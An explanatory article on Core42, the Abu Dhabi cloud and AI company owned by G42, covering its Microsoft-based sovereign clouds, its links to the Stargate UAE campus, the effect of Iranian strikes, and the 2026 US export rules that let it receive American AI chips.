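# Core42: the Abu Dhabi cloud company and the dispute over American AI chips in the Gulf

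## What Core42 is, who controls it and what it sells

Core42 is a cloud computing and artificial intelligence (AI) company in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It rents out processors for training and running AI models, operates cloud services for government departments, banks and other regulated organisations, and sells access to other companies' AI models. Its parent is G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Since July 2026, US export rules have listed Core42 among the companies that may receive advanced American AI chips in the UAE without an individual licence. Whether that is wise depends partly on Core42's links to both countries, since an American partner is involved in much of what it sells and Sheikh Tahnoon is at the top of its chain of ownership.

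Press coverage often confuses Core42 with G42 and with Khazna, the G42 company that builds and runs data-centre buildings. Core42 supplies the computing services that customers log in to. A contract, chip licence or accusation may concern only one of these companies.

### Formation and control

G42 created Core42 in October 2023 by merging three of its businesses, Inception, G42 Cloud and Injazat. It had set up Inception, an AI research company, in 2018 and G42 Cloud in 2021, and had acquired Injazat, an information technology firm, in 2020 through a larger share deal with Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund (Middle East AI News, *G42 merges Injazat with G42 Cloud and Inception*, 2023). G42 promised very large customers a single supplier of cloud services, high-performance computing, applied AI research, cybersecurity and systems integration. Middle East AI News considered this range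 a risk because some of the world's biggest technology companies had struggled to run such broad portfolios at a profit.

In 2024 G42 partly reversed the merger by making Inception a standalone company again. Inception took with it the work on Jais, the Arabic-English language model it had launched in August 2023. Core42 kept the infrastructure and services business, which is most of what it sells today.

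Sheikh Tahnoon, Abu Dhabi's deputy ruler and a member of its ruling family, is G42's chairman and controlling shareholder. Mubadala took a stake in 2020, when it handed Injazat and Khazna to G42. Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, paid $800 million for a minority stake in April 2021, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. All three investors have a senior executive on G42's board: Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala, Egon Durban of Silver Lake and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. They can see what G42 is doing and argue about it, but they do not control G42 or its subsidiary, Core42.

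Core42's first chief executive was Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer. The current one is Talal Al Kaissi, who ran G42 Cloud before the merger. Core42 called him interim chief executive in a 2026 announcement, but Business Today Middle East's *Talal Al Kaissi, CEO, Core42; Acting Group Chief Global Affairs Officer, G42* (2026) listed him as chief executive in June. He spent nine years as a commercial affairs adviser at the UAE embassy in Washington and took part in the negotiations with NASA over the Emirates Mars Mission. This diplomatic experience is useful to Core42 because it needs the US government's permission to buy American AI chips, its main input.

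### What Microsoft's money brought

Microsoft described its investment in G42 as a minority stake, without giving a percentage, and said that G42 would move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's public cloud. The two companies also signed a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement covering security, trade compliance and responsible use of AI. Despite the agreement's name, the American and Emirati governments are not parties to it, though they were closely consulted on the text.

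The deal strengthened Core42's existing partnership with Microsoft. G42 had committed in 2023 to Microsoft's cloud tools for governments, and Core42's best-known government product now runs on Azure. Staff have also moved from Microsoft to Core42. Sherif Tawfik, who managed the G42 partnership at Microsoft, joined Core42 in 2026 as chief business officer, and Core42's first commercial chief had been chief operating officer of Microsoft UAE.

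### The public cloud, followed through one record

Core42 sells two sovereign clouds, which are cloud computing services that let a state or regulated customer control where its data is stored and who can access it. The larger commercial offering, Sovereign Public Cloud, combines ordinary Azure services in the UAE with a layer of Core42 software called Insight.

An Abu Dhabi government department must classify a record before storing it in this cloud. Core42 accepts "Open" and "Confidential/Sensitive" material on the public cloud and sends "Secret" and "Top Secret" material to a separate private one. A resident's permit application, for example, would normally be allowed on the public cloud.

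The record then goes into a sovereign landing zone, a part of Azure that the department can set up from a Core42 template. The template turns policy into settings, such as the regions where data may be stored and how it must be encrypted. Microsoft does most of the physical and technical work from there, since the storage, the databases, the virtual machines that process the application and any AI service that summarises it are all Azure products on Azure infrastructure.

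Many Azure services by default encrypt data with keys that Azure generates, stores and manages, according to Microsoft's guidance for government customers. The department can instead manage its own key inside Azure, in a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module. Or it can keep the key outside Microsoft's cloud, so that Azure has to contact an external device whenever it needs to unlock the record. Core42's description of the product includes the external device. Core42 also offers Azure's confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on them.

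Insight monitors the department's settings and compares them with more than 200 technical controls based on the UAE's national cloud security policy and other frameworks. Core42 (2026) says the software weights failures by severity and suggests fixes. If an administrator set the permit records to be copied to a data centre in Europe, Insight should flag the change and lower the department's compliance score. According to Core42's *Sovereign Public Cloud Brochure Download* (2026), the software also sends alerts, records approved exceptions and produces reports for auditors.

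Insight checks whether a set-up meets the rules but does not run the underlying machines. In most of Core42's own descriptions, it monitors and advises, and the customer's staff make the repairs. Fast Company Middle East's *How Core42 is powering digital sovereignty in the UAE*, an article from the magazine's branded-content studio, goes further and credits the platform with enforcing data residency. The landing-zone settings can enforce some of it. Either way, a compliance dashboard depends on the honesty and competence of the company running the cloud it inspects, which here is Microsoft.

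### Processors and models for rent

The AI Cloud is a simpler business, in which customers rent processors to train a model, adapt an existing one ("fine-tuning") or run one for users ("inference"). Core42 offers chips from four American designers: Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. In October 2025 it added a self-service console. Core42 (2025) said customers could use it to start renting Nvidia's H100 processors within minutes and pay by the hour. In July 2026 the telecoms operator e& UAE began selling the same kind of capacity bundled with its network connections.

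Middle East AI News' *e& UAE, Core42 launch sovereign AI compute platform* gives a figure from the company's announcement of more than 86,000 processors for the AI Cloud. Core42's count covers sites worldwide, so it does not show how many are in the Gulf. Some of the largest installations are in the United States. Core42 reported in November 2025 that its cluster of AMD chips in Buffalo, New York, had reached the top 20 of the TOP500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers.

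Customers of the AI Cloud use its chips without ever taking possession of them. Export control specialists call this remote access, and it means that the location of the hardware does not reveal who is using it.

Compass runs on top of the processors and gives developers a single interface to more than 50 AI models, by the company's count. Developers would ordinarily need an account and separate connecting code for each supplier. The models include OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which is open-weight, meaning that OpenAI has published its trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Core42 can therefore host it on its own machines without sending customers' questions to OpenAI. On its website, Core42 claims that Compass handles more than 10 million requests a week, or about 17 a second, and promises 99.5% availability, which would allow about 44 hours of downtime a year.

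In December 2026 Core42 previewed a successor, Compass One, which it developed with Microsoft engineers. *Core42 previews Compass One, a sovereign AI runtime to govern where models* (Williams, 2026) describes a system that examines each request and chooses a model, a cloud and a type of chip according to the customer's policies, the cost and the speed required. A hospital could in principle send general questions to a frontier model abroad while keeping requests that contain patient data on a machine in the UAE. Compass One is also supposed to refuse requests that break the customer's rules, record the reasons for each choice and work in "air-gapped" installations, which have no outside connection. Its catalogue will include the Jais, K2 and Falcon model families from the UAE. Williams notes that the announcement omits pricing and pilot arrangements, and that customers will have to test the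 technical claims in real use.

### Who buys

Most of the customers Core42 names are Emirati institutions. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the UAE's largest, announced in March 2024 that it would work with Core42 to move its data centre and workloads to Azure, with Core42's control software on top.

The most important deal followed a year later. On 18 March 2025 the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for a single sovereign cloud across the emirate's government, designed to process more than 11 million digital interactions a day. The AED13 billion ($3.54 billion) mentioned in the announcement is the planned investment in digital infrastructure under Abu Dhabi's whole 2025–2027 digital strategy. The department gave no separate value for the Core42 agreement.

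Sheikh Tahnoon attended as deputy ruler and as chairman of Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology. Al Mubarak, the Mubadala executive, attended as a member of the same council. Two of the senior officials on the government's side therefore also sat on the board of G42, Core42's parent. Such overlap is common in Abu Dhabi, but it makes the contract weak evidence that Core42 would win similar work in open competition.

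In February 2026 the Central Bank of the UAE announced that Core42 would develop a sovereign cloud for the country's financial sector. In September Core42 signed a memorandum of understanding with the UAE Cyber Security Council to develop an AI cloud for Secret and Top-Secret government work, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026). The memorandum is a statement of intent and does not mean that a classified system is in daily use.

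Core42's total number of customers is less clear. A Core42 vice-president told Ahmad (2025) that more than 50 organisations relied on the company for their most critical workloads, among them the Abu Dhabi department, the bank and the UAE Accountability Authority. Core42 claims on its website to have more than 500 enterprise and government clients. The two figures may measure different things. But further down the same web page, the number of enterprise customers is given as "XX", which is a reason to doubt the page's other figures.

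### How sovereign is "sovereign"?

Microsoft and Core42 published a joint white paper on their cloud in May 2025. Microsoft (2025) said that sovereign clouds protect data from unauthorised access, "especially from foreign entities", and reduce reliance on foreign providers, although the cloud it was promoting runs on a foreign provider's infrastructure.

Core42 defines sovereignty more strictly than many of its rivals' marketing would require. Its *Balancing Innovation and Sovereignty in the AI Era* defines data sovereignty as data remaining subject to the laws of the place where they originate. The company accepts that keeping data inside the country is not enough, and its *Understanding Data Sovereignty* includes control over operations and technology as well as over the data. Under these definitions, American law is an obvious problem for the public cloud.

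Section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 2018 as part of the CLOUD Act, requires a cloud provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid order, whether the data are inside or outside the United States. Microsoft is an American provider, so an American court may be able to order it to disclose a permit record stored in an Azure data centre in the UAE, even if the record has never left the UAE.

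Microsoft faced this question under oath at a French Senate hearing in June 2025. Asked about French public-sector data, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's top lawyer, said he could not guarantee that the company would never pass it to US authorities without French consent. heise's *Not sovereign* (2025) also reports him saying that no such transfer had ever happened, and that Microsoft scrutinises every request and refuses those without a proper legal basis. The company must comply with valid requests, and this reasoning is not specific to France.

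Microsoft argues that the power is narrow and rarely used. In *The CLOUD Act*, it notes that investigators need a warrant or court order aimed at specific accounts, and that a provider can challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law. By the company's own count, disclosures of foreign business customers' content make up 0.008% of the law-enforcement demands it receives, and none has involved a public-sector customer. The law firm CMS takes a similar view in *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, describing the American reach as real but limited by legal process and technical safeguards. This should reassure a bank worried about routine snooping, but it is less reassuring for a government worried that Washington will badly want a particular file, because a low overall rate doesn't rule out a single disclosure. Microsoft's figure also covers only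 law-enforcement demands.

Encryption offers better protection. Microsoft can be made to produce a readable record if Azure manages the key, but it can hand over only scrambled data if the key is in a device outside its cloud that only the department controls. Confidential computing is meant to protect the record while it is unscrambled for processing, and Microsoft says this makes it unable to read the data without the customer's help. These protections cover only the workloads for which a department has set up both measures. Microsoft could also still withdraw the service, a fear that heise found among critics of American clouds in Europe.

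For its most sensitive customers, Core42 offers a system without Azure. Core42's *Signature Private Cloud* describes a system in G42-owned data centres in the UAE, with local key management, vetted staff in the country and no remote administration from abroad. The most isolated version has no external connection. Without Microsoft's involvement, a quiet disclosure is much harder to imagine.

The private cloud still depends on the United States. Core42 says that no "proprietary or foreign-controlled software" lies in the system's critical path, yet the same page lists Red Hat's version of OpenStack as the base of the platform. Red Hat is an American company. Its software is open source, so Core42 can inspect the code and could probably keep running it if ties were cut, but it would lose Red Hat's updates and support. American law may also reach Core42 directly. Microsoft's own paper says the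 CLOUD Act can apply to foreign cloud providers with any US presence, and Core42 has a supercomputer in Buffalo. Enforcing an order against classified Emirati files in a building that G42 owns would be harder. The United States has a more practical hold on the private cloud through its hardware. The processors and servers come from Nvidia, AMD and Dell, and Core42 cannot add more of the advanced ones unless American export rules allow it.

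## The Abu Dhabi AI campus and Core42's part in it

The UAE's largest planned use for advanced American processors is a data centre campus outside Abu Dhabi. G42 leads the project, so Core42 is often mentioned in discussions of it. But the partners' announcements describe no role for Core42 in the part now under construction, and most of the computing sites Core42 has publicly described are in the United States.

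### Three sizes of project

Developers measure the size of AI data centres by electrical power, because the power supply limits how many processors a site can run. Reports on the Abu Dhabi project give figures of 5 gigawatts (GW), 1 GW and 200 megawatts (MW), sometimes without explaining what each one covers.

The whole UAE–US AI Campus is planned to reach 5 GW on a site of about 10 square miles. President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended its unveiling on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The computing capacity is for approved cloud providers and American "hyperscalers", large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

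Stargate UAE is a 1 GW computing cluster inside the campus. Its first phase is 200 MW, or 4% of the campus total. Only this phase has buildings visible in the satellite images that the research group Epoch AI uses to track the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* reports two partly built data centres in November 2025 and no clear evidence of work on others.

The 4 GW outside Stargate UAE is much less certain. Maccioni (2025) reported for Reuters that in October 2025 Talal Al Kaissi, then G42's acting head of global affairs, said G42 was in "deep discussions" about it with other American hyperscalers. Al Kaissi now runs Core42, but his remarks were about G42's plans.

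### Who builds and runs Stargate UAE

The partners announced their division of labour on 22 May 2025 in a joint release, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (SoftBank Group, 2025). Under the plan, G42 builds Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies networking and security. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, is a partner but has no stated task.

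G42 has given the construction work to Khazna, its data-centre subsidiary, which it described as the developer of the cluster in an October 2025 progress update (G42, 2025). A month later, G42 said it was building Stargate UAE "for OpenAI" (G42, 2025). Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

Neither these announcements nor OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* mention Core42. Core42 has not publicly claimed a role either. Core42's *The G42 Intelligence Grid* (March 2026) explains the company's place in the "Intelligence Grid", G42's plan to supply AI as a utility, like electricity. It calls Core42's AI Cloud the "production engine" of this system but does not mention Stargate UAE. Core42's *Press Releases* lists ten announcements from January to July 2026, and none has a title about the campus.

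The partners in Stargate UAE have explicitly given the job of operating it to OpenAI and Oracle. G42 said in its October 2025 update that Stargate UAE would enable the Intelligence Grid, which Core42 says it operates. Together, these statements might suggest that Core42 will operate Stargate UAE, but "Intelligence Grid" is too loose a term to outweigh what the partners have said. In Zawya's *Explaining the Intelligence Grid*, a G42 spokesperson used it for the combined work of at least eight G42 companies, including Core42.

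Core42 could still take part later, either by selling any capacity that G42 keeps for itself or by becoming one of the approved cloud providers on the rest of the campus. The partners have announced neither arrangement, so the campus's 5 GW should not count towards Core42's size.

The capacity Core42 reports is much smaller. In June 2026 Core42 said it had expanded its site near Buffalo, New York, from 18 MW to 60 MW. It also listed computing sites in Texas, California and Minnesota, deployments in Italy and France, and a total of ten operational sites worldwide. Dell, one of its suppliers, says Core42 manages more than 70 MW across its data centres, though that figure may predate the Buffalo expansion. The first phase of Stargate UAE alone would be more than three times the size of the Buffalo site.

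Independent checks on Core42's capacity are scarce. Nanos, Nishball and Patel reviewed the company in *Core42/G42* for a ranking of firms that rent out AI processors. They could not get access to a Core42 cluster to test it, and listed the service as unavailable.

### Matching investment in the United States

The Abu Dhabi project came with a promise of Emirati money for American data centres. OpenAI described the deal as "dual investments": the cluster in Abu Dhabi, and UAE investment in Stargate, its data-centre programme in the United States. The promise in the joint release was broader, to expand UAE investment in American digital infrastructure. In November 2025 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the group would "continue to match" in the United States what it built in the UAE.

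None of these three statements includes a sum, a ratio or a deadline. "Match" could mean equal spending, equal power or comparable effort, and each would have to be checked differently. Equal power would be the most demanding reading, since it would eventually require 5 GW of American capacity.

Core42's American sites may be part of this effort, but they began before it. In a release on G42's website, the American data-centre company TeraWulf announced that it had leased Core42 more than 70 MW of capacity at the Buffalo site. They signed the lease in December 2024, five months before the unveiling in Abu Dhabi, so the campus deal did not produce all of the investment at the site. The later expansion is more likely to have come from the deal, and Core42 says it reflects G42's continuing investment in American AI infrastructure. In May 2026 Core42 also announced $550 million in financing from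 the bank HSBC for deployments in the United States and Europe, with none of it earmarked for Abu Dhabi.

### Microsoft's separate 200 megawatts

In November 2025 Microsoft and G42 announced a 200 MW expansion of data-centre capacity in the UAE. This is separate from the first phase of Stargate UAE, which is also 200 MW and which Khazna is also delivering. The companies' target for the first of the new capacity is the end of 2026, according to Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion*.

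The expansion will serve Azure and is part of Microsoft's $15.2 billion commitment to the UAE. TechInformed's *Microsoft, G42 announce 200-megawatt UAE data center expansion* divides that total into $7.3 billion by the end of 2025 and $7.9 billion from 2026 to 2029.

This project probably matters more to Core42's existing customers than Stargate UAE does, because Core42's public cloud for government departments and banks runs on Azure and the companies intend the new capacity partly for sovereign cloud work. Here too, Core42 provides only the software and services that run on the infrastructure.

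### How many processors 200 megawatts can run

Nvidia's GB300 system is a rack, or cabinet, of 72 processors. The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that each rack draws about 140 kilowatts (kW), according to Merit Street Media's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. That is about 1.94 kW per processor, including its share of the other equipment in the rack.

If all 200 MW reaches the racks, the calculation is:

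- 200,000 kW ÷ 140 kW per rack = 1,428 complete racks
- 1,428 racks × 72 processors = about 103,000 processors

This assumes that the 200 MW is power for computing alone and that the site can draw more electricity for cooling and everything else. Epoch AI makes the same assumption but lists the cooling system as unknown. The partners refer only to a "200-megawatt AI cluster" and don't define the term.

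The estimate is lower if 200 MW is the total for the site. If cooling and electrical losses use 0.3 watts for every watt of computing, about 154 MW would be left for the racks, enough for 1,098 of them and about 79,000 processors. The 0.3 figure is an illustrative allowance for a hot climate, since the partners have not published one. Storage and network equipment outside the racks would reduce both estimates slightly.

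A reasonable estimate for the first 200 MW is 80,000 to 100,000 processors. SiliconANGLE (2025) attributes an estimate of about 100,000 to Reuters but applies it to the whole 1 GW facility. That would mean 10 kW per processor, about five times TrendForce's figure, so the estimate makes sense only for the first 200 MW. At the same power per processor, the full gigawatt could run roughly 400,000 to 500,000 processors.

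G42 needs permission to import the chips as well as power to run them. In November 2025 the US authorised it to import the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 processors. These would draw about 68 MW, or roughly a third of the first phase's power.

### Construction so far

Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to June 2025. By October, G42 said it had ordered all the equipment with long delivery times and received the first mechanical systems. In December, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads Mubadala and sits on G42's board, said more than 5,000 people were working on the site. He promised that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*).

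The third quarter ended without the opening he had promised. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave only the year 2026 for the opening. On 23 November, Epoch AI listed the site as under construction, with no computing power in operation. The partners' original target was 2026, so an opening by the end of December would still meet it.

Epoch AI expects the two buildings to be running in December. It bases this on a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. That data centre is more than a year late and is now also due in December. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind it but were progressing faster. Epoch AI's latest satellite image dates from that month, before the war with Iran began in February 2026, so it cannot show whether the fighting delayed the work.

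State-backed companies kept building the campus after taking measures to protect workers at the height of the war, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

The completion date for the remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE is less certain. G42 said in October 2025 that the full gigawatt would take three years, which suggests late 2028. Epoch AI's median estimate is earlier, January 2028, and depends on eight more 100 MW buildings going up at about the pace of the first two. G42's date seems safer because the first phase has already missed one deadline.

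### Electricity for the full campus

At full capacity, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Running constantly at 5 GW, the campus would use 43.8 terawatt-hours a year, which implies that the country now uses about 175 terawatt-hours. On the same basis, Stargate UAE would add about 5% to national demand, and its first phase alone would add about 1%.

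If the 5 GW covers only the computers, the 30% allowance for cooling used above would raise the campus's demand to 6.5 GW, nearly a third of what the country uses now. The partners plan to supply the campus with nuclear, solar and gas power. Data centres run around the clock and solar output stops at night, so the campus will need the other two sources or a great deal of storage.

### Iranian attacks and the reported redesign

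The UAE had long presented itself as a safe place to build, but that changed after the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

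In April Iran's armed forces released a video in which they named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of what they said was its location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already been targeted by Iran during the war. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the first phase at $7.6 billion, concentrated in just two buildings.

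Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans as a result. Four of them said the campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering putting some facilities underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Other measures under discussion included drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. The first phase would probably stay where it is, with some added protection from air attack.

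G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that the project's details were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. OpenAI said it was making good progress with the UAE on infrastructure. Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati technology ministry did not respond to Reuters, and SoftBank declined to comment.

G42's reply is compatible with most of what the sources described. Work on the first phase can proceed as planned while officials redraw the later ones, and G42 did not deny that officials were redrawing them. A serious review was probably under way, since the sources, though anonymous, included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives.

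Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and construction times. Some later coverage sounded more certain. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) presents the change as a fact in its headline, although the article notes that the new plan is unconfirmed. The $30 billion in the headline is the cost of Stargate UAE, whose first phase is the part least likely to move.

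Spreading the later phases across several sites would limit the damage from any one attack, but it would make training large AI models harder, because the processors must exchange data constantly and this is easiest when they are close together. Answering users' questions is much easier to divide between sites. A dispersed campus would therefore suit a regional AI service better than training the largest models.

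Core42 faces the same physical threat even if it never works at the campus. Its sovereign clouds keep customers' data inside the UAE, and a customer barred from copying records to Europe can't keep a backup there either. Customers can spread data across several Emirati sites, but the March strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the country, so a second local copy may not be enough.

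## The case for supplying Core42 with American chips, and the rules that allow it

For most of Core42's existence, suppliers needed an individual licence from the US government to send advanced AI chips to the company in the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, introduced this requirement in October 2023, the same month that G42 created Core42. BIS lifted the requirement for Core42 on 10 July 2026, but only until 6 April 2027.

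### Licences and promises, 2023 to 2025

BIS sorts countries into groups and applies different restrictions to each. The UAE was in group D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. In 2023 BIS extended chip controls that had been aimed mainly at China to several more groups, including D:4.

The Biden administration did not want to shut the UAE out altogether. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes that the administration supported Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42. American lawmakers and national security officials helped shape the assurance agreement that came with Microsoft's investment, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Suppliers still needed licences.

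On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a broader Biden-era system of national tiers for chip access, but kept the 2023 requirement. That week the US and UAE governments agreed on a framework for technology cooperation. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) lists an AI data centre, "robust US security standards" and a joint working group to monitor progress, but gives no number of chips. TNW reports that the partnership allows for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year.

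The US granted the licences slowly. In October 2025 it approved exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle, but G42 was still negotiating, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. Bloomberg Law's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) quotes the department's condition that G42 meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

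G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which criticizes the later decision to relax the rules. By May 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

### What the July 2026 rule permits

According to TNW, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, approached the White House directly after the war with Iran began. In July BIS moved the UAE into group A:5, alongside Japan, South Korea and much of Europe. It published the terms in the Federal Register under the title *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

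The move alone would have freed almost every company in the UAE from the chip licence requirement, because BIS was by then enforcing it only for the D groups and for companies with headquarters in places such as China. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE specifically and made an exception to it. Suppliers may ship "advanced computing items", the AI chips and servers that US rules control by performance, without a licence if the final recipient and all end users are on a list of approved entities:

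- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out that licensing remains and that BIS must approve recipients by name, contrary to some press coverage that described the rule as making advanced hardware licence-free for the whole country. BIS gave Core42 its own entry and included only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, in G42's entry. It extended the American companies' approval to all their subsidiaries but used no such wording for G42, so G42's data-centre builder, Khazna, appears to be outside the list.

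BIS set no limit on how many chips Core42 may receive, a large change from the November authorisation. But Core42's approval covers only advanced computing items. The eight American companies can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a wider exception that covers some military goods, satellites and industrial equipment. BIS gives the example of thermal imaging cameras for data-centre security, which OpenAI could import under this exception. Core42 would need another exception or a licence.

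Separate controls on dangerous uses and users still apply. A supplier that knows its chips will be used in a nuclear weapons programme needs a licence even if the recipient is on the list. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to verify every end user and continue their usual sanctions and restricted-party checks.

### Four shipments

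If Dell sends a rack of Nvidia processors to Core42 in Abu Dhabi, and Core42 uses it to develop its own software, Dell needs no licence because Core42 is the final recipient and the only end user. Dell could also sell through a distributor that is not on the list, because the condition does not cover intermediaries.

A supplier would need a licence to provide the same rack to a state-owned oil company, because BIS approved government agencies but expressly excluded state-owned corporations and government contractors. Having Core42 take delivery would not remove that requirement if the rack then went to the oil company, which would still be an end user. The oil company could instead ask BIS to add it to the list. The Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it intends to look favourably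 on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor, even though MGX is not on the list.

OpenAI's subsidiary in the UAE could receive the rack without a licence, and its approval has no expiry date. Epoch AI expects G42 to own the chips at Stargate UAE. If it does, suppliers will need a licence to deliver chips to G42 once G42's approval expires, even if OpenAI is the only user. They would not need one to deliver the same chips directly to OpenAI.

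The last case is a shipment to Core42 on 7 April 2027, when the supplier will need a licence again unless BIS has renewed Core42's approval. The requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within the UAE, so Core42 could presumably keep running the chips it already had, but it could not transfer them to an unlisted company without permission. The public cloud that Core42 sells to government departments would be the least affected, because it runs on Azure and Microsoft's approval does not expire. Core42 would find it harder to expand its AI Cloud and private cloud in the UAE. It could still get chips for its sites in the United States as before, because supplying them involves no export.

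### Is a cloud customer an end user?

Core42 rents most of its processors to other organisations. If each customer counts as an end user, each must be on the approved list too.

US export regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. A bank that rents a processor by the hour uses it but never receives it. BIS did not mention cloud customers in the July rule. If it meant to count them as end users, Core42 could rent its licence-free chips to an Abu Dhabi government department but not to a private bank or hospital, which would be odd because renting out chips is Core42's business.

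Older guidance also suggests that customers are not end users. BIS advised in 2009 that selling computing capacity is a service outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Just Security assumes the same in arguing that earlier limits on Chinese remote access came from licence conditions, which no longer apply to chips exported without a licence. In November 2026 BIS introduced a separate licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS would have had less need for this rule if every customer already counted as an end user.

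An ordinary cloud customer is therefore probably not an end user. This is less certain for a customer that leases a whole cluster for several years and runs it itself, so a careful supplier would ask BIS before shipping chips for such a deal.

### Becoming "U.S. companies"

BIS wrote in its explanation of the July rule that G42 and Core42 would have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. It did not define the phrase, which could refer to where the companies are registered, where they are headquartered or who owns them. Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security.

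Becoming American may not be enough to keep the two approvals, because the binding part of the rule doesn't mention nationality. Both approvals expire automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so BIS would still have to act after a sale. If there is no sale and the companies have to reapply, they would need to apply by about 2 March to allow for the 30-day decision period and the five days BIS has to notify them.

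The Wall Street Journal reported in July that G42 was considering selling some shares to US investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). On 4 September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 said it did not comment on confidential discussions or potential transactions, according to TNW. It does not appear to have announced a sale since.

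American ownership would be less secure than TNW suggests, because BIS can remove any company from the list by changing the rule. TNW argues that ownership is attractive because it is the only arrangement that would not need renewing. A sale could also hurt Core42's private cloud, because the company would find it harder to promise customers freedom from foreign control if it had a majority American parent.

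### Why supporters want the chips to flow

Supporters of supplying the UAE with chips argue that other countries will build AI data centres anyway, and that the United States gains if they use American technology. David Scott, MGX's chief strategy and safety officer, made this argument at a dinner in Washington in June 2026. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* quotes him saying that a country wins the AI race by "having your technology diffused deeply around the world". Customers who have trained staff and written software for one supplier's systems find it expensive to switch.

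Core42 is a good example of Scott's point, since both its chips and its main government cloud come from American companies. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has made a similar claim about the whole country. According to *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026), he called the decision to let the UAE buy powerful chips a turning point in making American technology the standard.

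When Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied against the Biden administration's restrictions, they said that allies who could not buy American chips would turn to China, as Combs (2026) recounts in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. Both companies stood to gain from more sales, but their argument could still be right. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, whom the UAE Embassy quotes, thinks that Gulf data centres aligned with American firms could also help the United States outcompete Chinese AI in Africa and South Asia.

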